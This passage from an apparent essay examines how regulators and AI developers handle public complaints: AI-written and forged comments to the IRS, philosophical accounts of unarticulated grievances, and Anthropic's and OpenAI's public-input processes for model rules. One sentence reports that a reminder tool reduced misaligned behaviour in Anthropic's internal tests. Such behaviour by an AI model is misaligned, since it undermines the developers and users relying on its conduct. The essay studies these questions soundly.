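Repeated text once exposed forged comments. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, have noticed that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the IRS handles such comments and published its report in July 2026.

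One proposed IRS rule, on digital assets such as cryptocurrency, drew 44,821 comments, and another, on tax credits for clean hydrogen, drew 29,989. Some people commenting on digital assets said they had used AI, and others complained that the agency was being "spammed" with AI-written submissions that would drown out their own. Interest groups had given their members templates for the hydrogen comments. The IRS told the GAO that it had enough staff at the time and finished both rules roughly on schedule. But it has no policy on mass comments or comments written with AI, and no way to recognise those written with AI. It has used software that can find duplicates on about five proposed rules.

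The GAO recommended that the IRS write such a policy, and the recommendation was still open in August 2026. Some IRS offices have also discussed using AI to read the comments.

We shouldn't assume that a comment is worse because a machine helped to write it. Jaggar and Tobin pointed out that people who lack the right words are at a disadvantage in public argument, and a small trader who asks a chatbot to put his worry into official English is reducing that disadvantage. But the same tool lets one person pose as a thousand traders. IRS officials say they must consider every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it, so an organiser who once sent them one template to answer can now send a thousand variations.

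### What governments and scholars propose

Before the current AI tools existed, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, commissioned a study of the problem from a group of scholars. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla et al., 2022), the resulting article, separates mass comments, which many people send as part of a campaign, from computer-generated comments and from comments submitted in the name of someone who didn't write them. A single comment can be all three, but each category raises a different question. An official can reasonably ask who organised a mass campaign without suspecting anybody of lying. Using someone's name without permission wrongs that person, even when the comment is sensible.

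Balla and his co-authors concluded that such comments were not a crisis. They knew of no evidence that the comments had done widespread harm to particular rules, and thought the process was not generally undermined. They still thought agencies should adopt both simple and high-tech measures to limit the comments' effects. In 2021 the Conference recommended that agencies consider posting one example of a set of identical comments along with the total number, and that they flag computer-generated comments. It also wanted people to be able to ask an agency to remove a comment falsely submitted in their name.

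How reassuring the study is depends partly on what comments are for. Federal law requires agencies to consider relevant points, and a federal appeals court remarked in 1987 that rulemaking is not a democratic process in which the majority of commenters wins. If officials follow that principle, 20,000 copies of a bad argument do no more damage than one. But the board in Southern California is made up largely of politicians, and insiders there thought the number of comments had mattered. By contrast, the law professor Nina Mendelson argues in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2011) that agencies are too quick to ignore mass comments about values. When a law leaves an agency to decide how much money a gain in safety is worth, she thinks the agency should take some account of what the public values.

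Two bills would go further than advice. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would require federal agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human is submitting each electronic comment when it is submitted. Agencies would have to label mass comments and could post a single sample with a count of the rest. The bill says it would not affect how agencies consider mass comments, which it calls "a vital part of the regulatory process".

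The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version of the Comment Integrity and Management Act by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026. According to Legis1, the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. LegiScan's page on the bill (2026) showed no further action as of August, so it was still well short of becoming law.

Checking at the moment of submission is a good idea, as the Southern Californian regulator's 167 unanswered messages show. But the bill's check is only that the commenter is human, and a human forger would pass it. Washington's sign-in page already had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, and the Unmitigated Risk post notes that commercial services solve them by hand for $1 to $3 per thousand. A link sent to the commenter's own email address would catch more stolen names, since the real Senator Hunt would have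 had to click on it. It would also put off some real people, including those who fear retaliation if an agency knows how to reach them. In the hospital example, those are the cleaners, whose complaints were the most informative.

California's Senate Bill 1159 deals with impersonation more directly. It would ban knowingly using AI to give the false impression that a real person had contacted a government agency. Agencies would not have to treat bot messages as if people had sent them. Residents could still use a chatbot to improve a letter, provided they wrote about as often as an ordinary person would. The legislature passed the bill in August 2026, and it was due to reach the governor in September. CiviClick says it supports the bill and already complies with it.

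The bill leaves out forgers who don't use AI, such as those who submitted millions of names in 2017. It would also be hard to enforce when nobody can tell what software a campaign used, as is still the case in Southern California a year after the vote.

### What volume can show

Whether a complaint is valid depends on its facts and its principle, and repeating it changes neither. The number of complaints can sometimes be evidence about the facts, but only if the complainants decided independently. Suppose ten consultants at the hospital each decide independently whether to complain about a change, at the rates given earlier, and all ten do. The probability that the change is wrong rises from 30 per cent to about 96 per cent. If their association decides for them, and would have sent ten letters or none, the ten letters count as only one complaint, and the probability is 39 per cent. If a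 lobbyist would have sent the letters whatever the hospital did, the probability stays at 30 per cent.

An inquirer can learn more from a smaller number of unconnected complaints than from many that come from one source. If 40 patients who have never met report the same rash after taking the same tablets, their doctor should suspect the tablets. If she instead receives 40,000 copies of a form letter about the tablets, she learns that someone organised a campaign, and she should read the letter once.

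A false name does much more damage to a letter that reports experience than to one that makes an argument. "The fee on gas heaters costs more than it saves" is an argument, and an official can check the figures even if the letter is a forgery. "I can't afford to replace my heater" is a report, and its value depends entirely on who says it. If nobody by that name wrote the letter, the official has learned nothing about whether anyone can afford a new heater. Officials who need to know how a rule affects poor tenants would do better to visit some than to rely on such letters.

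The number of people a rule burdens matters in itself. Parfit thought that small benefits to many patients could outweigh a large benefit to one, and on that view officials should want to know how many people a rule affects. Counting letters is a bad way to find out, because it misses people who don't write, like Olson's 200,000 customers. The 90,000 opponents in Washington were about 1 per cent of the state's population and were not a random sample.

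Legislators also have a legitimate interest in what voters want, which is a separate question from whether a law wrongs anybody. They have better ways to learn what voters want than an open web form. After Washington passed its tax, opponents filed more than 500,000 signatures in July 2026 for a measure to repeal it, The Spokesman-Review's *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot* (2026) reports. That was nearly double the number needed to reach the November ballot, and election officials can check the signatures against voter records. Even if every signature were genuine, a millionaire who thinks the tax unjust would still have to explain why.

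## Valid complaints the tests would turn away

All three tests start by asking for the principle behind a complaint. Many people with valid complaints can't explain them, sometimes because their society has no accepted words for what has happened to them, and an inquirer who applied the tests strictly would turn these people away. A millionaire with a weaker complaint about a tax can hire someone to explain why he thinks it unjust.

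### Anger without a principle

MacLachlan, in *Unreasonable Resentments*, traces the problem to philosophers' well-meant effort to defend resentment against its bad reputation. They defined it, much as Rawls did, as anger at a wrong. On this definition, a victim who resents an attack is standing up for her own worth, and other people have a reason to listen. MacLachlan agrees that much anger fits the definition but worries about anger that doesn't.

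An official who rejects a complaint of sex discrimination because the employer's records contradict it may be mistaken, but he has treated the complaint as a moral claim and looked for evidence. When someone's anger matches no familiar type of wrong, officials do neither.

MacLachlan would widen the definition in three ways. People resent injuries to others they care about or identify with, as well as to themselves. They resent it when someone lets them down or shuts them out, even if they had no right to better treatment. And they resent conditions that have built up over years, with no single injury to point to. She thinks philosophers could allow for the first two by defining "injury" more broadly, but that the third is harder to allow for.

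One of her examples is Canada's residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their families for much of the twentieth century and were notoriously abusive. A judge in Nunavut wrote of one former pupil's "great yearning to know a life that has never been lived". Dividing that loss into separate wrongs, each with a date and a culprit, would leave out much of it. Around the time of the government's apology in 2008, some other Canadians also became resentful. One asked online why he should pay for crimes "nobody in my family ever committed".

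His complaint is much easier to state as a general rule than the former pupil's. "Nobody should pay for a crime they didn't commit" is a good rule, but it doesn't fit this case, because the Canadian state was responsible for the schools, and taxpayers cover a state's debts, including those from before they were born. An inquirer who listened first to whoever had the clearest principle would have started with the weaker complaint.

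MacLachlan goes further and argues that no standard of "reasonable" resentment can be politically neutral. Whether people's anger sounds reasonable depends on which wrongs their society already recognises, and powerful groups have the most influence over that. She borrows an example from the philosopher Alison Jaggar, of people who receive welfare payments and resent them when others expect gratitude. Their resentment looks like mere bad manners to anyone who thinks the economy is fair, and looks like a moral complaint only to someone who already suspects that the economy has been unfair to them.

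A defender of the standard could say that a complainant need only believe that someone has wronged her, not convince anyone else. MacLachlan replies that this still leaves the burden of proof on the likely victim, who may be unable to make sense of her anger if nobody around her recognises it. The American writer Dorothy Allison, who grew up poor in the South, once spoke about lesbian life to a friendly church group. She left angry, "though I did not know why", and only later saw contempt in their questions.

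MacLachlan doesn't claim that all such anger is justified. Her examples of things people resent include taxi drivers with strong accents and efforts to make places accessible, which is roughly Gus's view of ramps. She says we have to pay attention to these resentments to learn which matter, but she offers no method for telling them apart. She also admits in a note that her most persuasive cases are ones we can now recognise as unjust. These cases show that unexplained anger is sometimes a response to a real wrong, but not how often.

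### Before sexual harassment had a name

The best-known example of a wrong without a name comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Carmita Wood worked for eight years in a physics department at Cornell, where a senior professor repeatedly rubbed up against her and once kissed her in a lift against her will. She began to have pains in her neck and back, asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had quit. She didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the state refused her claim.

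Wood then went for help to Lin Farley, who taught a seminar at Cornell on women and work. Farley's students had already been talking about unwanted advances in their summer jobs. When the students, Wood and the women on the staff compared notes, they found that every one of them had had a similar experience and none had ever told anyone. In 1975, they needed a phrase for a poster and settled on "sexual harassment".

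Fricker calls Wood's earlier predicament *hermeneutical injustice*, from the Greek word for interpreting. It happens when people can't make sense of an important part of their experience, or can't explain it to others, because their group has had little say in developing a society's shared concepts. A patient whose disease no doctor has identified also lacks a word for what is wrong, but Fricker regards that as bad luck, not injustice. Women lacked a word for harassment partly because few of them were judges, editors or professors. The professor also lacked the word, but he benefited from its absence.

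Engelstad explains in *Should Political Philosophers Attend to Victim Testimony?* why such gaps tend to last. Accepting a concept like sexual harassment means accepting that the behaviour is unjust, which challenges the arrangements that allow it. People who do well under those arrangements have no particular reason to look for a word for it.

Suppose a fair-minded inquirer had applied the three tests to Wood's complaint before 1975, and that Wood hadn't minded when another colleague hugged her at a party.

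| Test | Where the complaint fails | What the inquirer would write down |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalizability** | Stating the rule | "Personal reasons" contains no rule. "Nobody should flirt at work" is a rule, but she doesn't accept it. |
| **Consistency** | Naming the relevant difference | She objects to a kiss from one colleague but not to a hug from another, and can't say why. |
| **Reasonable rejection** | Listing the burdens | One woman's embarrassment, against the end of ordinary friendliness for everybody. |

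The last mistake is the hardest to notice, because the inquirer could apply the rest of the test correctly. Embarrassment about flirting looks like a matter of taste, and Scanlon excludes tastes. The list leaves out her real burden, which was having to either give up her wages or be alone with a man who groped her and was too senior to refuse.

The complaint passes all three tests once someone finds the right words for it. "Nobody should have to put up with unwanted sexual attention to keep a job" is a rule that men can rely on too. It explains why the hug was different from the kiss, and putting up with such attention is a far heavier burden than keeping one's hands to oneself. A complaint should count as failing only if its principle doesn't hold up, and her not having stated a principle doesn't show that.

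### What envy can reveal

Envy can matter to an inquiry about justice even though it needs no principle. Rawls distinguished envy from complaints that rest on a principle, but he still used excusable envy, the kind that comes from wounded self-respect, to check his own theory. He worked out principles of justice for people who feel no envy, then asked whether a society that followed them would produce so much excusable envy that he should reconsider them. He expected hostile envy when people doubt their own worth, daily life keeps reminding them of the gap between themselves and others, and they see no constructive way to improve their position.

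Suppose the consultants at the hospital have a dining room with a view of the garden. Kofi, a night cleaner, can't stand the sight of it and wants the hospital to close it, although he would gain nothing if it did. That is envy by Rawls's definition. An inquirer who asks Kofi about his evening learns that the cleaners have no room of their own, that they eat on the stairs, and that porters move them on. Kofi hasn't complained about this because he assumes cleaners always live like that. He has a valid complaint, though closing the dining room wouldn't fix it.

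Some later philosophers think envy and resentment are closer than Rawls allowed. MacLachlan cites Marguerite La Caze's suggestion that people often envy things they think others don't deserve, even when the other person's success does them no harm. In a 2013 article on Rawls, Jeffrey Green went further and defended what he called reasonable envy towards the very rich. He argued that even a fairly just society can't fully stop great wealth from buying unequal influence over politics and education.

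None of this makes envy a reliable guide. A consultant who envies a colleague's bigger office may also say that it damages his self-respect. The inquirer would find that he has an office, a salary and a press officer to speak for him, and could end the inquiry.

### Hearing complaints before judging them

If complainants can't state a principle, somebody else has to help them look for one. Kitcher gives this job to society. Under his method, democratic contractualism, people examine a complaint in what he calls an ideal conversation. According to Kellogg's list of the principles, the conversation must represent everyone with a stake, and proposals must fit the best available information.

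Kitcher doesn't expect people to set their feelings aside. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports his view that human beings invented morality to make up for their limited sympathy. People using his method therefore have to open themselves to one another's needs as well as arguments. He intends the method for practical use and considers France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which brought together 150 people chosen by lot, a good start.

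Two of Kitcher's principles would help people in Wood's position. One says that societies should periodically review their assumptions about what kind of life suits which people, even if nobody has complained. The other says that using such an assumption as a reason not to listen sympathetically is grounds for an inquiry. If an official had said that a secretary should take a professor's attention as a compliment, that remark would have justified one.

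But powerful people often prefer not to have the conversation. A commentator in Kitcher's own book objects that moral progress has mostly been a history of power, some of which the dominated eventually seized. Kellogg says that nobody invited the suffragists to converse, and Kitcher counts this as an error that a better method would have corrected. It is hard to see who would have corrected it, since the men who could have invited them already had the vote.

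### Making the powerful answer

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks people in power rarely correct their own biases, however good the arguments against them. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) begins with William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder in South Carolina who edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a textbook's case against slavery and found that he couldn't refute it without giving up his republican principles, but he went on justifying slavery.

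Intelligent reformers had the same trouble. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson discusses the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women. He wanted women to have their rights immediately but would have made most enslaved people wait decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin. A consistency test would have revealed this inconsistency, but neither Condorcet nor the many reformers who agreed with him seem to have applied it.

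Anderson's remedy is what she calls *contention*, in which people who live under a rule complain about it, demand that others change it, and disrupt business until those in charge can't carry on as usual. She would make the powerful justify the rule to the people it affects. Contention can also supply evidence, even from people with no training in argument. Anderson points out that enslaved people kept escaping north, while no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. This was evidence against slaveholders' claim that enslaved people were better off than poor workers in the North.

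*Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) uses this approach to say when a change in a society's norms is progress, without assuming that today's norms are right. If people changed their minds through a process that reduces bias, or by trying out different ways of living together, we have some reason to trust the result. Anderson's 2014 lecture adds that such experiments work best if everyone affected can help design and interpret them. After emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people fought over the terms of their new employment, which influenced what others understood freedom to mean.

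Bad causes can also disrupt business. In the interview, Anderson calls the hundreds of thousands of people who organised against slavery very strong evidence that it was unacceptable. But white southerners also organised in large numbers to keep their schools segregated. Anderson can reply that contention corrects the biases of power only when it comes from below, and theirs did not. That reply works for segregation, where it was clear who had the power. It helps less with the indebted taxi driver, who has less power than Uber but more than the unlicensed driver he wants to keep off the road.

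Abolition is also a convenient case for Anderson's theory, because we already know which side was right. To find out how reliable contention is, we would need to study campaigns that changed people's minds for the worse as well. Anderson claims only that methods like hers deserve more confidence than private reflection, and the examples of Brisbane and Condorcet support that claim.

### When anger becomes a claim

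The third answer asks more of the people who are angry. Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, defends consciousness-raising, in which people in similar positions compare their experiences until they see their situation differently, as the women at Cornell did. She holds that it can justify a moral claim against others, including those who never come to see things the new way, but only under certain conditions. Her process runs roughly as follows, though the order can vary:

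1. Someone feels a "gut refusal" to go along with a practice.
2. She compares her reaction with those of others in the same position, away from people who might pressure them into dropping it. They ask whether she is overreacting, whether one person is behaving badly, or whether anyone in her position would be vulnerable.
3. The group looks out for bias, including the bias of its own more powerful members, and tries out new words for what is happening.
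4. It suggests a cause and tests the suggestion against whatever evidence it can find, including social science.
5. If the explanation holds up, the group makes a moral claim.

Haslanger calls a refusal that stops at the first step whining, whatever its tone, because it gives others no reason to act differently. A claim that passes all five steps is *pro tanto*, meaning it counts for something but other claims may outweigh it.

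She illustrates the early steps with a 2019 case from a Maryland high school, where girls discovered that boys had rated their looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. Forty girls then went to the school office to protest, and at a long meeting several described earlier harassment and abuse. The boy responsible said afterwards that he had lost sight of the consequences because such talk was normal.

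The fourth step is meant to exclude groups that only appear to have learned something. Haslanger's examples are neo-Nazis and campaigners who believe that vaccines harm their children. Parents in an anti-vaccine group may be sincere, support one another and all tell the same story. But they joined because their children fell ill after a vaccination, so we should expect their stories to match. To learn whether vaccines caused the illnesses, someone has to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children did this in 2019 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and found no increase in autism. Farley's students had signed up for a seminar about work, so their agreement was much better evidence.

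Haslanger concedes that testing isn't always this simple. Some claims are about values, so no study could refute them. Social scientists also may not yet use the new concepts. She says a fuller defence would need an account of objectivity, which she doesn't give. So her conditions exclude the parents much more clearly than they would exclude a group whose errors are mainly moral.

Engelstad also thinks that activist groups can correct many of the problems with victims' testimony, since a group that misunderstands its own oppression is unlikely to end it. She argues that political philosophers should pay attention to this testimony because victims often know about injustices that others can't easily see. She accepts that it can be unreliable and that prejudiced listeners may not believe it. A speaker may leave things out because she expects the listener to misunderstand or punish her, which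 the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls *testimonial smothering*. Some victims share the prejudice, and Engelstad cites research in which 40 to 50 per cent of members of disadvantaged groups showed implicit bias against their own group.

That seems too hopeful, because campaigns can succeed with a bad explanation and a good slogan. Discussion also makes people's accounts less independent. Ten cleaners who have agreed on a story give an inquirer little more evidence than one, as with the ten letters written by the consultants' association. It makes sense to record each person's account before the group meets, if possible, and then rely on the group to put the complaint into words.

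### Who gets heard

A duty to hear everyone could help people who complain for a living. Suppose a city ombudsman has 200 hours a month. A professionally written complaint takes 2 hours to assess, and a confused one takes 10 because someone has to sit down with the complainant. If 80 professional complaints and 20 confused ones arrive in a month, hearing them all would take 360 hours. If the ombudsman starts with the professional ones, she finishes all 80 and has time for only 4 of the confused ones. If lobbyists then send her 20 more professional complaints, she hears no confused ones at all.

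MacLachlan can fairly answer that strict tests also favour practised complainants, who always have a principle to cite. But she doesn't say how to divide the 200 hours. Engelstad draws on Dotson for part of an answer. Nobody can consider every fact, and failing to listen is unjust only when it does some harm. But the ombudsman often can't know whether not listening would do harm until she has listened.

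Kitcher has the most developed answer to which complaints should be investigated first. A complaint counts as urgent if well-informed representatives of every perspective, starting from sympathy with the complainants, would endorse it as urgent. Order of arrival and volume don't count, so twenty thousand form emails would not move a complaint up the list. His limit on the choice between urgent complaints is too weak. According to Kellogg's list, a group goes wrong if it investigates one complaint while everybody ranks a neglected one as more urgent. So if nine of ten representatives put the cleaners' complaint ahead of a dispute about parking and the tenth disagrees, the group may still choose parking. Majority rule would be better here, though the majority might have little interest in the cleaners.

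This worry applies most to Anderson's approach, because disruption favours people who can organise, and Olson showed that these are often small groups with a lot at stake. The night cleaners can't strike if their agency can drop them without notice. Her best reply is the evidence from escapes, since an inquirer can study what people do without waiting for them to protest. If cleaners leave one ward three times as often as any other, the hospital should find out why, even if it has never received a complaint.

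Haslanger avoids much of the problem by not asking others to act on a bare refusal. A lobby group that invents a grievance would also have to show that its explanation fits the evidence. But her conditions require time, trust and some knowledge of social science, which the people with the worst jobs are least likely to have. Wood found words for her experience with the help of a university seminar, but many women with the same experience had no such seminar. MacLachlan's objection about the burden of proof therefore applies to Haslanger too, though Haslanger spreads the burden across a group.

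People who have to prove a complaint need not find the words for it alone. The ombudsman could reserve half her hours for people who can't yet state a principle, which would let her hear 10 of the 20 confused complaints and 50 of the 80 professional ones. She would help those 10 people put their complaints into words, and ask a few unconnected people in the same position whether the same thing has happened to them. Then she would apply the usual tests to everybody. If she can't find the words in the time she has, she should record the complaint as unresolved, so that someone can reopen it when another person describes something similar.

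This kind of help doesn't favour every grievance. An ombudsman helping a passenger who resents taxi drivers with strong accents might suggest the rule that a driver should understand where the passenger wants to go. That rule is reasonable, and a driver can satisfy it by showing the address on a screen. If the passenger is still angry, the ombudsman can ask what else is wrong. He may mention a driver who overcharged him, which she can check against the receipt. If he says only that he shouldn't have to listen to foreigners, she can reject that principle.

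## How AI developers collect and filter objections now

An ombudsman can meet with someone whose complaint is unclear, but companies that build AI systems hear from far more people and rarely speak to any of them. Two of the largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, each publish a long document on how their models should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. People who find ChatGPT too timid about politics are objecting either to the rules in such a document or to how well the model follows them. Both companies have asked members of the public what the rules should be and have published a good deal about what they did with the answers.

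### Collective Constitutional AI

Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT learn from vast amounts of text, and their developers then train them further to answer in particular ways. Anthropic does part of this further training with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers and picks the one that best fits a written principle. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the public supplied the principles, run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation.

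The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilot runs without this filter produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people. Someone who has never heard of chatbots can still have a complaint about one, for example if a landlord uses it to answer tenants.

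Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Each participant had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding any. Together they wrote 1,127 statements, which the researchers turned into principles in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive statements, irrelevant ones, and any too badly phrased to understand. This left 275.
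2. They used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the proportion of the first group who agreed with it multiplied by the proportion of the second.
3. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score to get in was 0.723.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

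Most grounds for removal in step 1 concern a statement's form, but "irrelevant" was broader. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution would not enable a model to report anything. That reason made sense for a chatbot that could only talk, but it no longer applies once a model can send emails, and the statement is a moral demand either way.

The researchers rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could, but rewriting can also change what a statement demands. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users", which no longer covers a woman who receives a harassing message that a user asked the model to write.

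The scoring in step 2 was strict. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent support in each to pass, and one with 95 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other scored 0.57 and failed. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements failed. The researchers chose 95 ideas to keep the two constitutions comparable and to make training more likely to succeed, reasons unrelated to the merit of the ideas left out.

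*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)*, a paper by legal scholars, objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. However, the scoring method gives the smaller opinion group some protection. Even if everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement, it would fail if more than 28 per cent of the smaller group did not agree. Statements received about 139 votes each on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group, so around 14 people could have blocked a statement.

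But this protects only people who vote alike often enough to form a group. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.81 and is included. Those objectors may be the people with the most to lose from the rule, and Scanlon's test would start with them. The votes can't identify them because they don't record people's reasons or how much they have at stake.

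The majority sometimes supported a minority's interests anyway. The public's constitution included a principle favoring answers that suit people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution had not specifically covered. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

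### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices, without reading the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec.

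OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by the Model Spec's rules to find out whether participants disagreed with the document. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, and OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret them differently.

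OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rules closer to participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to pick up on indirect hints of suicide, a preference the automated method had missed.

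Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans already under way and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. OpenAI says changes to rules ranked higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. The outcomes below come from OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's post. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same outcomes.

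| Subject | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Reworded to say that it is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party | The old wording was unclear |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted, although many participants wanted it | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, although many participants wanted it | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards first |

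OpenAI's reason for rejecting tailored political content is the kind that counts under the reasonable rejection test. A participant who wants a leaflet written for one voter is thinking about a single request. The voters a campaign might manipulate with thousands of such leaflets have a stronger objection, and they weren't taking the survey. So OpenAI had grounds for overruling a popular preference. We can learn much less about merit from the deferral of erotica, because OpenAI accepted that request and postponed it.

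In each case OpenAI was judging objections to its own rules. It admits that it didn't check with participants whether its final proposals matched what they meant. A participant who had wanted frank answers about politics could have found out whether the proposals reflected that only by reading the revised document.

### What disappears when criteria are combined

The same survey asked people for criteria that a good answer should meet. Participants could rate criteria supplied by OpenAI on a scale from −10 to 10 and write their own. According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used language models to remove participants' own criteria that didn't follow the instructions (such as "I like this"), contradicted themselves, were too vague or subjective to apply, or had little to do with the prompt. About 15,000 criteria remained across 986 prompts.

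OpenAI published two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict with one another. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how he can legally avoid hiring them. In the full version, participants wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection to discrimination but also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core version includes neither request. In it, the model should warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only advertising. These criteria are sensible, but they omit the objection that discrimination wrongs women, probably because it conflicted with the request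 for neutrality. Someone reading only the core version would not know that participants had made a moral complaint.

### Objecting to the published rules in late 2026

People can also object to the published rules outside of surveys. OpenAI's arrangements for this are more open than Anthropic's. OpenAI describes them in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in the announcement of its current constitution.

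| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| **How outsiders are heard** | Feedback forms, published criticism and surveys | Experts and groups that Anthropic consults; it also hopes for published criticism |
| **Who approves changes** | Staff from several departments | Not stated |
| **Test for accepting an objection** | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI says that it has made many changes to its Model Spec because of public feedback, and that anyone on its staff can propose one. It lists qualities it wants in the document, including clear wording and consistent rules. A reader can cite that list when two rules conflict, but has nothing similar to cite when a clear and consistent rule seems unfair.

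OpenAI's notices of changes to its Model Spec give little detail about the role of outside feedback. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credits external feedback, along with the company's own research, for a major revision. The latest revision, on 18 August 2026, clarified the principles for teenage users and how the model should handle false premises, among other changes. The entry in *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't say whether anyone outside the company had asked for these changes.

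Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026 after seeking comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. It said it hoped that "an external community can arise to critique documents like this". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergy. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports Anthropic's talks with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company says "might inform" the constitution.

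At least one of those talks led to an experiment. Scholars of character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, though Anthropic hasn't worked out whether the reminder or the pause made the difference.

Outsiders have also given Anthropic the criticism it hoped for. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, written for the Integrity Institute, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues ask the company to define its ethical terms by reference to human rights law. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a reader who thinks the constitution treats Claude as a person in some places but forbids it to pass itself off as "a person" in another. Anyone can check this consistency objection against the text. Evaluating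 the request about human rights law requires an argument over which principles should govern, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how the company would conduct one.

Consulting invited experts avoids the mass campaigns that overwhelmed American regulators. But the experts Anthropic names are mostly people whose work involves stating principles. A user who vaguely senses that a chatbot has treated her with contempt is more like Carmita Wood, who couldn't say what had happened to her. Such a user is unlikely to be invited. If she fills in a form and nothing changes, she can't tell whether the company disagreed with her, thought the change too expensive or never read what she wrote.

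### Why a rater might exaggerate

Much of a model's behaviour comes from ratings instead of written rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The developer pools the ratings, so each rater has some influence on the result, and a rater who understands this may gain by exaggerating.

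Suppose ten raters score how cautious a model should be from 0 to 10, and the developer averages the scores. Nine want 4 and one, Leila, wants 6. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 4.2. If Leila answers 10 instead, the average rises to 4.6, which is closer to what she wants.

Raters who only choose between two answers can exaggerate too, because developers commonly infer how strong a preference is from how often a rater shows it. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is how much more the rater values A. A rater who mildly prefers cautious answers might choose them 60 times out of 100, which gives a *d* of about 0.4. If she exaggerates by choosing them 95 times, *d* is about 2.9, and the developer will conclude that her preference is about seven times as strong as it is.

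The scores in OpenAI's full set of criteria are open to something similar. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average gets a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so that one person's rating of 10 would give it the same weight. The researchers describe the score as only one way to combine the ratings, and I have no reason to think participants knew how the score would work.

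Collective Constitutional AI gave participants a different reason to misreport their views. They knew that their input would produce rules for a chatbot, and only 95 ideas could be included. If a participant knew about the limit and cared most about privacy, she could help a privacy statement by voting against popular statements she mildly agreed with.

### The price of honest ratings

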